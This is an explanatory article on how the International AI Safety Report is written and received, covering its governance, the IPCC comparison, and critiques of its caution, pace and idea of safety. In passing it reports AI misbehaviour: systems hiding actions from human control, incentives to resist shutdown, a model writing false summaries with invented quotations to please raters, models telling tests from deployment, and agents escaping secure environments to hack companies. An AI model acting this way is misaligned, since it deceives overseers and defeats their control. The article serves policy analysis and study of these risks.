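# Reception and criticism of the International AI Safety Report

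## What the reports are and how they are written

The International AI Safety Report reviews scientific research on general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks), such as the models behind chatbots and software agents. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support the review. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the review, and the British government hosts its secretariat. An interim report appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

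Supporters value the reports as a shared account of the evidence in a field where experts disagree widely. Critics have called them too cautious and too slow, and have objected to their handling of catastrophic risk and their idea of safety. Much of that argument depends on how the reports are written, especially on how little control governments have over the text.

### From Bletchley to the second report

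The report was commissioned on 2 November 2023. The summit chair's statement of that day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), lists 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union as represented at Bletchley. Bengio's team was to summarise the best existing research on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day, without producing new findings. It would identify research priorities but make no recommendations on policy or regulation. The report was due before the next summit, about six months later.

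The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), met that deadline, in time for the Seoul summit of May 2024. It listed 75 contributing experts, including a panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. New Zealand, which was not on the Bletchley list, had joined. Bengio acknowledged in a closing note that, because of the short timetable, the report left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. He said the environment and unequal access to AI needed more room.

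The next publication was planned for the last quarter of 2024 but came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted 96 experts. The contributor list breaks them down as follows: Bengio, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 other writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, nominated the panel's members, who make up about a third of the 96. Some accounts miss this distinction. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, describes all 96 as nominees.

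Two short Key Updates followed in late 2025 to cover developments between annual editions. The second report came out on 3 February 2026, before the Delhi summit, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They no longer treated bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage separately, partly so that the report would complement a new UN scientific panel on AI. The United States still had a nominee on the advisory panel in July 2025 but is not among the nominating countries listed in the second report.

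| | Interim report | First full report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Summit it preceded or accompanied | Seoul | Paris | Delhi |
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Who nominated the panel | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | Over 30 countries and international organisations |
| Risks with a section of their own | 13 | 13 | 8 |

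### What the reports cover

The first full report has three main parts, which cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to address those risks. A model counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. This definition includes AlphaFold 3, which works only in structural biology but handles many different problems there. The report excludes autonomous weapons, which other international forums discuss, and "narrow" AI built for a single task, such as screening job applicants. It also does not assess the benefits of AI, though Bengio and the other contributors call them vast and tell policymakers to weigh them.

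All three editions sort risks into the same three classes.

*Malicious use* covers harm that people deliberately cause with AI, such as by making biological weapons. The first full report describes experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The report adds that building a real weapon would still require substantial resources and expertise, and that secrecy around the relevant research made the risk difficult to assess fully.

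*Malfunctions* cover unintended harm, from a chatbot's false medical advice to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report found broad consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Experts disagreed about the years ahead. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention.

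*Systemic risks* come from the wide use of AI across society more than from the abilities of any one model. For instance, if many banks and hospitals rely on the same few systems, a single bug could disrupt them all at once.

Each class of risk includes some harms that have already happened and others that may never happen, so readers have to look at the individual risk to judge how well founded a warning is.

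The reports follow the Bletchley mandate on policy. They describe methods that companies can use and regulators can require, and explain the weaknesses of each, without advising any government to require them. Bengio and the other contributors did give some very general advice in the conclusion to the interim report, where they called it urgent, on precautionary grounds, to reach agreement about the risks and to devote resources to studying and reducing them. But none of the editions backs a particular law, treaty or standard.

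### Who writes, who comments and who decides

The drafting rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (1 February 2024), a short document of principles and procedures. They concentrate authority in the Chair, Bengio, who appoints the writers and senior advisers. After hearing the advisory panel, he makes the final decision on the report's scope and content, including the wording of the final version.

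The writers come mainly from universities and research institutes. The interim report had 17 writers, including the scientific lead, and the first full report had 30. They work from published research, and for the first full report they considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Bengio wrote a note under his own name covering the eight weeks between that date and the report's publication.

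Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite work that has not gone through peer review, the checking by other specialists that journals require. They commit instead to using "high-quality" sources and give six signs of quality. A good source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier research, discusses objections in good faith, explains its methods, states its limitations, and has influenced other scientists. These are indicators rather than strict requirements, so the choice of evidence rests on the writers' judgement. The last sign is hard to apply to very new work, which has had no time to influence other scientists.

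Bengio and colleagues describe how drafts of the second report are reviewed. Specialists outside the team read early drafts of the parts in their field. The team then puts together a full draft and sends it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate".

Bengio deliberately excluded private-sector input from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. That rule barred companies from contributing but did not bar their employees from the panel, and Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. For the first full report, Bengio opened the review to industry on the grounds that companies drive much of the progress in AI and research its risks. Fourteen companies and 19 civil-society bodies reviewed it. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft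 and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI joined the reviewers for the second report. Reviewers can raise objections and make suggestions, but they have no vote under the rules.

They do not give one to the governments' nominees either. Bengio chairs the Expert Advisory Panel, which must meet at least twice during the writing of each report. Its members helped shape the scope of the interim report and later commented on the full draft. The July 2025 list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes professors from Brazil and India, Canada's chief science adviser, and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Under the same notice, members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries. For the second report, Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy.

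When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first look for wording that all can accept. If that fails, Bengio, as Chair, decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may ask for a note of dissent in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, who among other things found the tone too negative. The contents list of the first full report does not include such a page.

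The rules require the writers to state where scientists at large agree, and to explain in the main text where and why they disagree. The passage on loss of control is typical in setting out three opinions without choosing one. In both the interim and the first full report, the contributors say they also "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the supporting governments, or necessarily those of any individual contributor, including Bengio.

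Britain has a larger role than any other country. Its AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, hosts the secretariat, and staff from Mila work alongside it. The secretariat handles recruitment, advises Bengio on whom to appoint, convenes the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The British Crown owns the copyright. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government web page that accompanied the first full report, stated that Britain would keep the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home. Britain still hosted the secretariat for the second report.

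Industry and government influenced the content but did not control it. Companies reviewed the draft, and civil servants sat on the panel that commented on it, so the same page's statement that neither had any influence is too strong if taken literally. Bengio writes that he insisted on the scientists' complete independence and that the British government agreed to it. The published rules support his account, since they contain no step at which a government can block a sentence.

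The provisions on organisation and disputes explicitly apply only to the interim report and the first full report, and the document calls for a review before any further edition. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the panel and its procedures, still presented the 2024 document as the one in force. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process for the second report, with an independent writing team under the Chair and a panel that only advises.

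### How this differs from the IPCC

People often compare the project with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. When the UK government announced the drafting rules in the project's early months, it said that the practice of bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. The two procedures differ, however, in the role they give governments.

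Governments take part in almost every stage of an IPCC report. Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, member governments decide whether to prepare a report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. They also nominate authors, and elected scientific bureaux choose from these nominees and other experts. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts normally have eight weeks to review. Governments and experts then both review a revised draft, for at least eight weeks. The authors then prepare a final draft and take it to a meeting of government representatives.

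At that meeting, the Summary for Policymakers needs "approval", which the IPCC defines as detailed discussion and line-by-line agreement. The long chapters behind it need only "acceptance", which means governments agree that a chapter is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through its sentences. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapter's content, and the cover must state that governments have not approved the text in detail. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may make substantive changes only to bring it into line with the approved summary.

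The chapters of the International AI Safety Report and of IPCC reports are produced in more similar ways than the usual contrast implies, because scientists are responsible for the text in both. The summaries differ more. A government can withhold its agreement to any sentence in an IPCC summary, but no government approves the executive summary of the AI report, which is written by the same independent team as the rest. Panel members who object to a sentence in the AI report can argue with Bengio and, if that fails, ask for a footnote.

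The timetables differ just as much. The IPCC (2024) publishes its comprehensive assessments every five to seven years. Its current cycle began in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, and it has scheduled the concluding synthesis of its *Seventh Assessment Report* for late 2029. Bengio's team delivered its interim report six months after the work was commissioned, and had published two full reports by February 2026.

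## Consensus, caution and speed

In July 2024, two months after the interim report appeared, the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held a closed workshop on how the world should assess the risks of AI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on that discussion in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They called the interim report the most significant step so far toward a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. They found its overview sober and credited it with acknowledging the main areas of uncertainty and debate, "no small feat" given the time and resources available. One of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had also helped to write the interim report.

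Pouget and colleagues also listed four limits. The interim report covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect societies widely. It dealt only with risks, though many countries and companies care at least as much about benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain alone had set the procedures and given the Chair full editorial control. The report's writers relied on published sources and had no way to include classified data, company data or public input. Pouget and colleagues regarded these limits as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project.

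Its larger argument is that no single organisation could remove them all. An ideal assessment would come out at least once a year, cover every important issue, use current data and win acceptance from governments everywhere. These aims conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a report that they helped to write, but their involvement slows the drafting and can dilute the findings. A wide scope attracts countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, and Pouget and colleagues counted China and France among them. But it also gives everyone more to disagree about, and Britain or the United States might object that it weakens the discussion of risk. Insisting on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to AI companies.

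They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce one on the model of the IPCC, with member states closely involved, a cycle of several years, and a scope that could include benefits as well as risks. A separate body would publish the other every year, with independent scientists in charge and a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI. This annual report would resemble Bengio's, but with more countries and a permanent home. The paper names three possible hosts and a weakness of each. The network of national AI safety institutes faced an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body, had weaker funding. Until something else was ready, Britain might have to carry on. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for cooperation between states, notes that many researchers also wanted Bengio's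 report to continue.

Something close to this arrangement now exists. The second report has a narrower scope than the first, and a UN scientific panel released a broader preliminary report in July 2026, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which links the two more closely than the shared advisers and staff that Pouget and colleagues had in mind.

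### Does the need for agreement weaken the text?

When many parties must agree on a document, each can weaken the claims it dislikes. By this argument, the final version of the International AI Safety Report contains only claims too weak for any party to object to.

The history of climate assessment supports the argument to some extent. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a technical workshop, similarly argues that the IPCC's consensus structure has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and that its outputs have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. A similar body for AI would face the same pressure, because developers have strong commercial and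 geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

Both warnings, however, concern bodies whose members have to reach a consensus. Bengio's report does not need one, because he has the final say on the text and no government has a veto. A milder form of the pressure remains, since he and the secretariat look first for wording that every panel member can accept, and the report owes part of its standing to the governments behind it. But the second report came out without an American nominee on the panel, so the report does not need the support of any one government, even that of the country with the leading AI companies.

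Reviewers can ask for stronger wording as well as softer, and the companies, civil-society groups and government nominees who commented on the first full report are unlikely to have all pushed in one direction. Ireland's nominee recorded his dissent over the interim report's tone, which he would have had no reason to do if any panel member could have softened the text at will.

Writers may still soften the text without outsiders knowing, because the published editions do not mark which sentences changed after review. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the first full report, adds that readers do not learn how the contributors chose which risks to include. If the contributors left a risk out, readers could not tell from the wording.

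The interim report contains several statements that an AI company would probably not have chosen, which counts against the claim that only weak statements survive a consensus process. Bengio and the other contributors wrote that developers understand little about how their own models operate, and that no known method gives strong assurances against harm. They also kept opinions that some contributors reject, including the prediction that progress will slow down and the prediction that it will be extremely rapid, both of which a text limited to common ground would have dropped.

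Much of the report's caution comes from deep disagreement among experts, for instance over future progress. Some researchers think that recent gains involved meaningful advances in understanding and reasoning. They expect that far more computing power, perhaps with a few moderate new ideas, could bring AI to a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others think that today's systems lack basic components of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to form abstractions from limited data. They believe that more computing power will not supply these and that the necessary breakthroughs could take many years. Bolder editing could have favoured one side, but the experts would still have disagreed. Bengio and the other contributors warned that they would often offer no confident view because scientists were still working towards a consensus.

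The rules on sources also make the report more cautious. Because it contains no original research, a danger that few people have studied appears in it as a lack of evidence. In May 2024 the report found "no strong evidence" that existing systems posed a risk of helping people to develop weapons such as biological ones. It added that researchers had scarcely assessed large-scale threats from future systems, a qualification that a hurried reader could easily miss.

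### Three descriptions of the pace of progress

How fast AI will improve affects almost every risk in the reports, and all three editions address it.

| | Interim report (May 2024) | First full report (January 2025) | Second report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pace | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | A slowdown or plateau, the current rate, or dramatic acceleration |
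| Period | Coming years, including the near future | Coming months and years | Until 2030 |
| What the outcome depends on | Whether more computing power and data are enough, or breakthroughs are needed | The same, and whether a new form of scaling succeeds | For example, shortages of data or energy, or AI speeding up AI research |

The range is as wide in 2026 as it was in 2024, but it is presented differently. The first two editions mostly report what various experts believe. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe possible outcomes, give examples of what could bring them about, and add that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. They also draw on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. This is more useful to governments, which can do little with the knowledge that experts disagree but can watch for energy shortages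 or for AI doing AI research. In October 2026, *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review of the field, listed "AI is building AI" first among the year's developments (Benaich, 2026). Bengio and colleagues give this as the condition for dramatic acceleration, though AI can help build AI without speeding up progress dramatically.

Comparing the report with what Bengio and his lead writers publish under their own names gives a rough test of whether the collective process softens the wording, and it seems to. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an October 2025 opinion article for the news site Transformer, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote that recent advances suggested capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". The second report, led by the same three people, came out less than four months later. Its summary calls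 a plateau plausible and does not state which outcome is most likely. Governments need not be the cause of the softer wording, since three authors can offer a shared judgement in an opinion article, while the report has to reflect research on which its many writers and advisers hold different views.

### Other ways to reach agreement

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write all three editions, thinks people expect the wrong thing of them. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), he distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but notes that it identifies only agreement that scientists have already reached. He would not extend its remit, since the synthesis alone takes more than a hundred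 people many months. He sees no established process for forming a consensus.

He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to take this on, using the way IPCC scientists work together as a model. They meet repeatedly in specialist groups and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. When they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of likelihood, and may set out the competing interpretations. This practice would help make the AI report less vague. None of the summaries of future progress above gives a probability for an outcome, and "plausible" could mean five per cent or fifty. Experts could put numbers on their views without anyone having to accept a stronger claim.

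Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which have an obvious interest in AI policy, but he believes it can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. That may be optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can withdraw from reviewing one paper, but a consensus on regulation could affect the employers of a large share of the participants.

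He also partly disagrees with the Carnegie and Oxford Martin paper about the value of having several bodies. He thinks that overlapping efforts to gather evidence do little harm, but that rival attempts to declare a consensus would split the field. His objection is weaker if the bodies cover different subjects, as Pouget and colleagues intended.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises where AI researchers agree about which safety research matters most. Because it is meant to record shared views, it fits the lowest-common-denominator description better than Bengio's report does. It can still be specific, since people who disagree about how likely a danger is can agree that someone should study it. The contributors do not claim that such research will be enough, or even that a lack of it is the main obstacle to managing risk. They worry that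 some kinds of incident will persist even though established technical practices could prevent them.

### Can an annual report keep up?

Even if the report were as bold as its critics would like, it could still arrive too late. Bengio and his colleagues have conceded much of the criticism about its speed.

Delay matters because of what the first full report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to decide before much evidence exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may catch them unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. The report describes two kinds of policy that may ease the problem. One triggers specific precautions when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence that a model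 is safe before they release it.

Companies face the dilemma too. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because the models could provide information about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed a risk.

Between the first full report's cut-off for evidence and its publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which Bengio discussed in a note. o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and on some of them it beat many human experts. It made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or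 even accelerate", and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since his colleagues wrote their risk assessments. But there was no public information about how o3 handled open-ended work in the real world, so he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

The note was quick to produce because the drafting rules did not require any government to approve it, but it was one person's reading of a few test results. A collective treatment took much longer. The UK government published the first Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, in October 2025. In the foreword, Bengio wrote that significant changes could occur within months, "sometimes weeks", too fast for a single yearly publication. The update reported that the best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields,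 compared with less than 5% for models released in early 2024. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, as PR Newswire announced in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

Some statements in the reports soon became outdated. In May 2024 the contributors saw no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By January 2025 they were describing systems that could find and exploit some software vulnerabilities on their own. In August 2026 *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The 2024 statement may well have been correct when it was written, but a legislator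 who relied on it two years later would have been badly misinformed.

AI advanced just as fast in mathematics. Both the first Key Update and the second report cite gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems have known solutions. Five months after the second report, *AISN #77* (2026), an earlier issue of the same newsletter, covered an AI solution to a long-standing open problem.

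More frequent updates can reduce this kind of error if they are evenly spaced, but the 2025 updates were not. Eight and a half months passed between the first full report and the first Key Update, and then two updates and a new annual report came out within sixteen weeks. When Australia's Department of Industry revised its web page *Second key update* (2025) in June 2026, it still counted only two updates since January 2025.

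Frequent publication can also confuse readers. In October 2025 the UK government's update stated that AI could complete some coding tasks that take people over two hours. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the figure at about half an hour. The later figure was lower because it counted tasks that systems completed reliably, while the October one counted tasks on which they succeeded half the time. Many readers who follow every publication will miss such differences.

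No publication timetable can supply evidence that does not exist yet. Test scores are available within days of a model's release, but effects on jobs and productivity take longer to appear and to measure. Test scores are also among the least dependable evidence. The first Key Update cites an analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' text and the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other programming tests. This suggested that the models had memorised some of the questions in training.

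Bengio sees the larger delay in managing AI's risks. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published on the day the second report came out, he said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. His example was a late 2025 cyberattack by a group, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, that used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. He argued that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. Governments would learn of the problem sooner from a quarterly report than from an annual one, but they would still have to decide what to do about it.

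## Catastrophic risk and the meaning of safety

Most of the argument over the reports' tone is about AI-assisted biological attack, cyberattack and loss of control. The evidence on each of these dangers grew more worrying with each edition, but it rarely showed how likely the worst outcomes were.

| | Interim report (May 2024) | First full report (January 2025) | Second report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
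| Biological attack | No clear evidence that AI helps attackers more than the internet does | Some AI-written plans better than experts' plans, but value to novices uncertain | Several developers unable to rule out that new models could help novices |
| Cyberattack | Success on basic tasks, failure on multi-step ones | Success on tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminals and state-linked groups actively using AI |
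| Loss of control | No significant risk from known systems | Still no meaningful risk, but modest progress in relevant capabilities | Capabilities still lacking, but models more often tell tests from real use |

### Biological attacks and cyberattacks

Researchers who study biological misuse try to measure "uplift", meaning how much more a malicious person could do with AI than with existing resources such as the internet. The interim report noted that few studies had measured uplift and that their results were mixed. Those studies had tested only access to information. An attacker would also need practical laboratory skill, and nobody had tested whether AI could supply it. The report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, because too little research existed.

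By January 2025 Bengio and his colleagues had added chemical weapons to the risks they discussed. AI models had sometimes written better plans than experts, but Bengio and his colleagues did not know how useful those plans would be to a novice. Better evidence was hard to get, partly because realistic tests are often too dangerous. They concluded that rapid progress made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks" from models in the near future. This conclusion describes the limits of the evidence and gives no probability. Readers who fear AI can take it as a warning, and sceptics as an admission that nobody has shown the danger to be real.

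Cyberattacks are easier to study, because researchers can test AI on practice targets. Bengio and his colleagues cited results from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest set up by two US government research agencies. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, detected 79% of the software vulnerabilities, while GPT-4o, released that May, detected 21%. On another set of challenges, however, models working without guidance solved none that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

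The same skills help defenders. Google used AI to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the discovery led to a fix. The first full report predicted that AI would favour attackers only under certain conditions, for instance if hospitals could not afford the tools criminals were using. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they still could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

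### Loss of control

Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. According to the first full report, some experts think it could lead to humanity's marginalisation or extinction. In the more reserved interim report, Bengio and the other contributors pointed out that even an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse.

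In the first full report, Bengio and his colleagues distinguish passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI and stop checking them, perhaps because they trust the system or because a competitor has done the same. In the active kind, the AI system works against human control, for example by hiding what it is doing. Most research, and most of the report's section on loss of control, concerns the active kind.

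Active loss of control would require an AI system that had the necessary capabilities and used them. It might do so because someone instructed it to, or because it was misaligned, meaning that it tended to act against the intentions of its developers and users. One cause of misalignment is training that rewards the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, human raters had too little time to check an AI system's summaries properly, and the system learned to write convincing but false ones, some with invented quotations. A system can also learn the wrong behaviour from correct rewards. Researchers trained one to pick up a coin in a video game, but the coin always appeared in the same place. When they moved it, the system went to the old location and ignored the coin.

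Some researchers also rely on a mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable system has an incentive to prevent a shutdown, since most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere. The interim report cautions against reading too much into this argument because most of the proofs assume a randomly chosen goal, while developers have considerable influence over the goals of real systems.

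Both editions list the same three opinions on how likely loss of control is, ranging from implausible to likely. The wording changed only for the middle opinion, which stresses how severe the outcome could be. The May 2024 interim report describes this group as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk, and the January 2025 edition changes that to "modest-likelihood". Neither edition says how many people hold each opinion. The interim report explained that researchers had no agreed method for assessing the probability, and that expert opinion could not replace research.

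Later in the section, the first full report says that if progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will develop the necessary capabilities within several years. If progress is slower, Bengio and his colleagues wrote, it probably will not. Much of the disagreement about loss of control is therefore about the pace of progress, and a government with a view on pace can already partly judge the risk. The executive summary lists the three opinions without this explanation.

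### Too negative or too mild?

Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee on the advisory panel, recorded his concern that the interim report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text describes the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might reduce the report's influence on policymakers. His note does not dispute any estimate of risk.

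Seoighe had some grounds for his objection. The interim report's conclusion lists large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and humanity's loss of control over AI among the worst outcomes, but it also describes benefits for education, medicine and research, and states that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. The first full report went further to meet the objection, whether or not Seoighe prompted the changes. It warns that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and adds that in most applications, most of the time, AI makes people and organisations more effective.

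Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objected from the other side in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, published a week after the first full report. Bengio's team had concluded that the best available techniques for managing risk often have highly significant limitations, and that none offers the quantitative guarantees usual in other safety-critical fields. Dobbe called this conclusion "unsatisfying" and wrote that it "should alarm policy makers and practitioners" and lead them to think about safety differently. He also disliked how the report balanced views on scaling, the practice of improving models by making them bigger. The report mentions the critics of scaling, he wrote, but still presents it as potentially pivotal to progress.

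Dobbe does not claim that the report understates the chance of extinction. The case for even-handedness about the likelihood of loss of control is fairly strong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quoted the first full report's passage on the subject and accepted that experts did not agree. It called for better methods, such as trying to estimate the chance of success of each of the most promising strategies for controlling AI. Until someone does this, a report that chose a side would go beyond its evidence, though it could still include how many experts hold each opinion.

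### Dobbe's case for system safety

Dobbe works in system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. He draws mainly on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. Whether an AI system is safe depends on how the model, the software that runs it, the people who use it and the procedures they follow interact, so nobody can establish its safety by examining the model alone.

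Dobbe argues that the report's glossary defines systems and safety more narrowly. It defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. This definition leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Such definitions influence which remedies people look for, because operator training, working procedures and bans on particular uses all lie outside a system that ends at the interface.

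He also thinks the report confuses safety with reliability, a mistake Leveson has found repeatedly in the history of the field. He cites the report's finding that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe behaviour, which concerns how dependably a model performs. A facial recognition system can be very dependable, but its accuracy makes it more dangerous when someone uses it to persecute a minority. Conversely, AI models sometimes get aviation weather forecasts wrong, but crews can update the forecasts with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes, so a mistake may be expensive without endangering the flight.

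The first full report describes malfunctions as a source of harm that users do not intend. Dobbe replies that once developers know how a model malfunctions, the harm is foreseeable and they should have to prevent it. Otherwise the blame may fall on ordinary users who could not realistically have spotted the fault.

His most far-reaching argument concerns what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the limits that physical materials place on engineers, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do, or even what it should not do. When something goes wrong, they tend to add another layer of software because a full redesign would take too much time or money. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case. Their own developers cannot explain how they work inside, and other companies build products on top of them, which further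 separates the programmers from the people who depend on the result.

He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers have to derive safety requirements from a particular use, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. For many safety-critical jobs he would prefer simpler models, or no AI model at all.

The argument does not fully support the slogan. If safety belongs to whole systems, then a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, and the aviation example shows an unreliable model working inside a safe system. A general-purpose model could also work safely in a workplace with trained staff and well-understood hazards. Dobbe partly accepts this when he asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers, "In some ways, yes." His case is strongest for a chatbot that millions of people use for purposes its developer never considered,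 since nobody can write safety requirements for all of those purposes.

The facial recognition example is also less damaging to the report than it looks. Malicious use is one of the report's three classes of risk, and the glossary's definition of safety mentions use for "nefarious purposes", which Dobbe acknowledges leaves room for a broader view. He also acknowledges that the report's chapter on managing risk opens by discussing system safety in terms close to his own, including organisational structures and human factors, but objects that the idea is missing from the executive summary, the part that a busy minister is most likely to read.

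The report's treatment of loss of control supports his argument better than some of his own examples do. Passive loss of control is a typical system-safety problem, because it arises from misplaced trust and competition between organisations and could happen even if the model never malfunctions. The first full report covers it in one paragraph and includes it in a diagram before discussing active loss of control.

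The second report came somewhat closer to Dobbe's position. Bengio and colleagues describe "defence-in-depth", in which developers layer several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. They expect some incidents to happen anyway, and devote a section to how societies can absorb them, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure. They also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict its real-world usefulness or risk. Dobbe was one of the edition's informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with him about hazard analysis for AI, was a core writer.

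Layered safeguards do not amount to system safety. Several filters around one model are the kind of add-on software that Dobbe criticises, and they may all share a weakness. He would start with a particular use, such as advising patients in a clinic, and work back to what the model must and must not do there. The report's section on resilience is closer to his view, but it deals with society at large, which is not a designed system.

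One can agree with Dobbe and still address catastrophic risk. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's methods of accident and hazard analysis to loss of control. It also draws on earlier research on global catastrophes for the idea of tracing how a loss of control would affect critical systems, how the damage would spread, and how attempts to prevent it might fail.

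### How much should the report cover?

Seoighe also objected that the interim report left out too much. He asked for an assessment of how generative AI affects information, education and democracy, and of the regulations that could reduce the harm. He called it "a significant omission" that the report did not cover human-rights assessments made before developers build and release AI systems. Dobbe, who connects AI with ecological damage, inequality and threats to democracy, saw that broad outlook reflected in the first full report, but objected that the report did not justify its list of risks.

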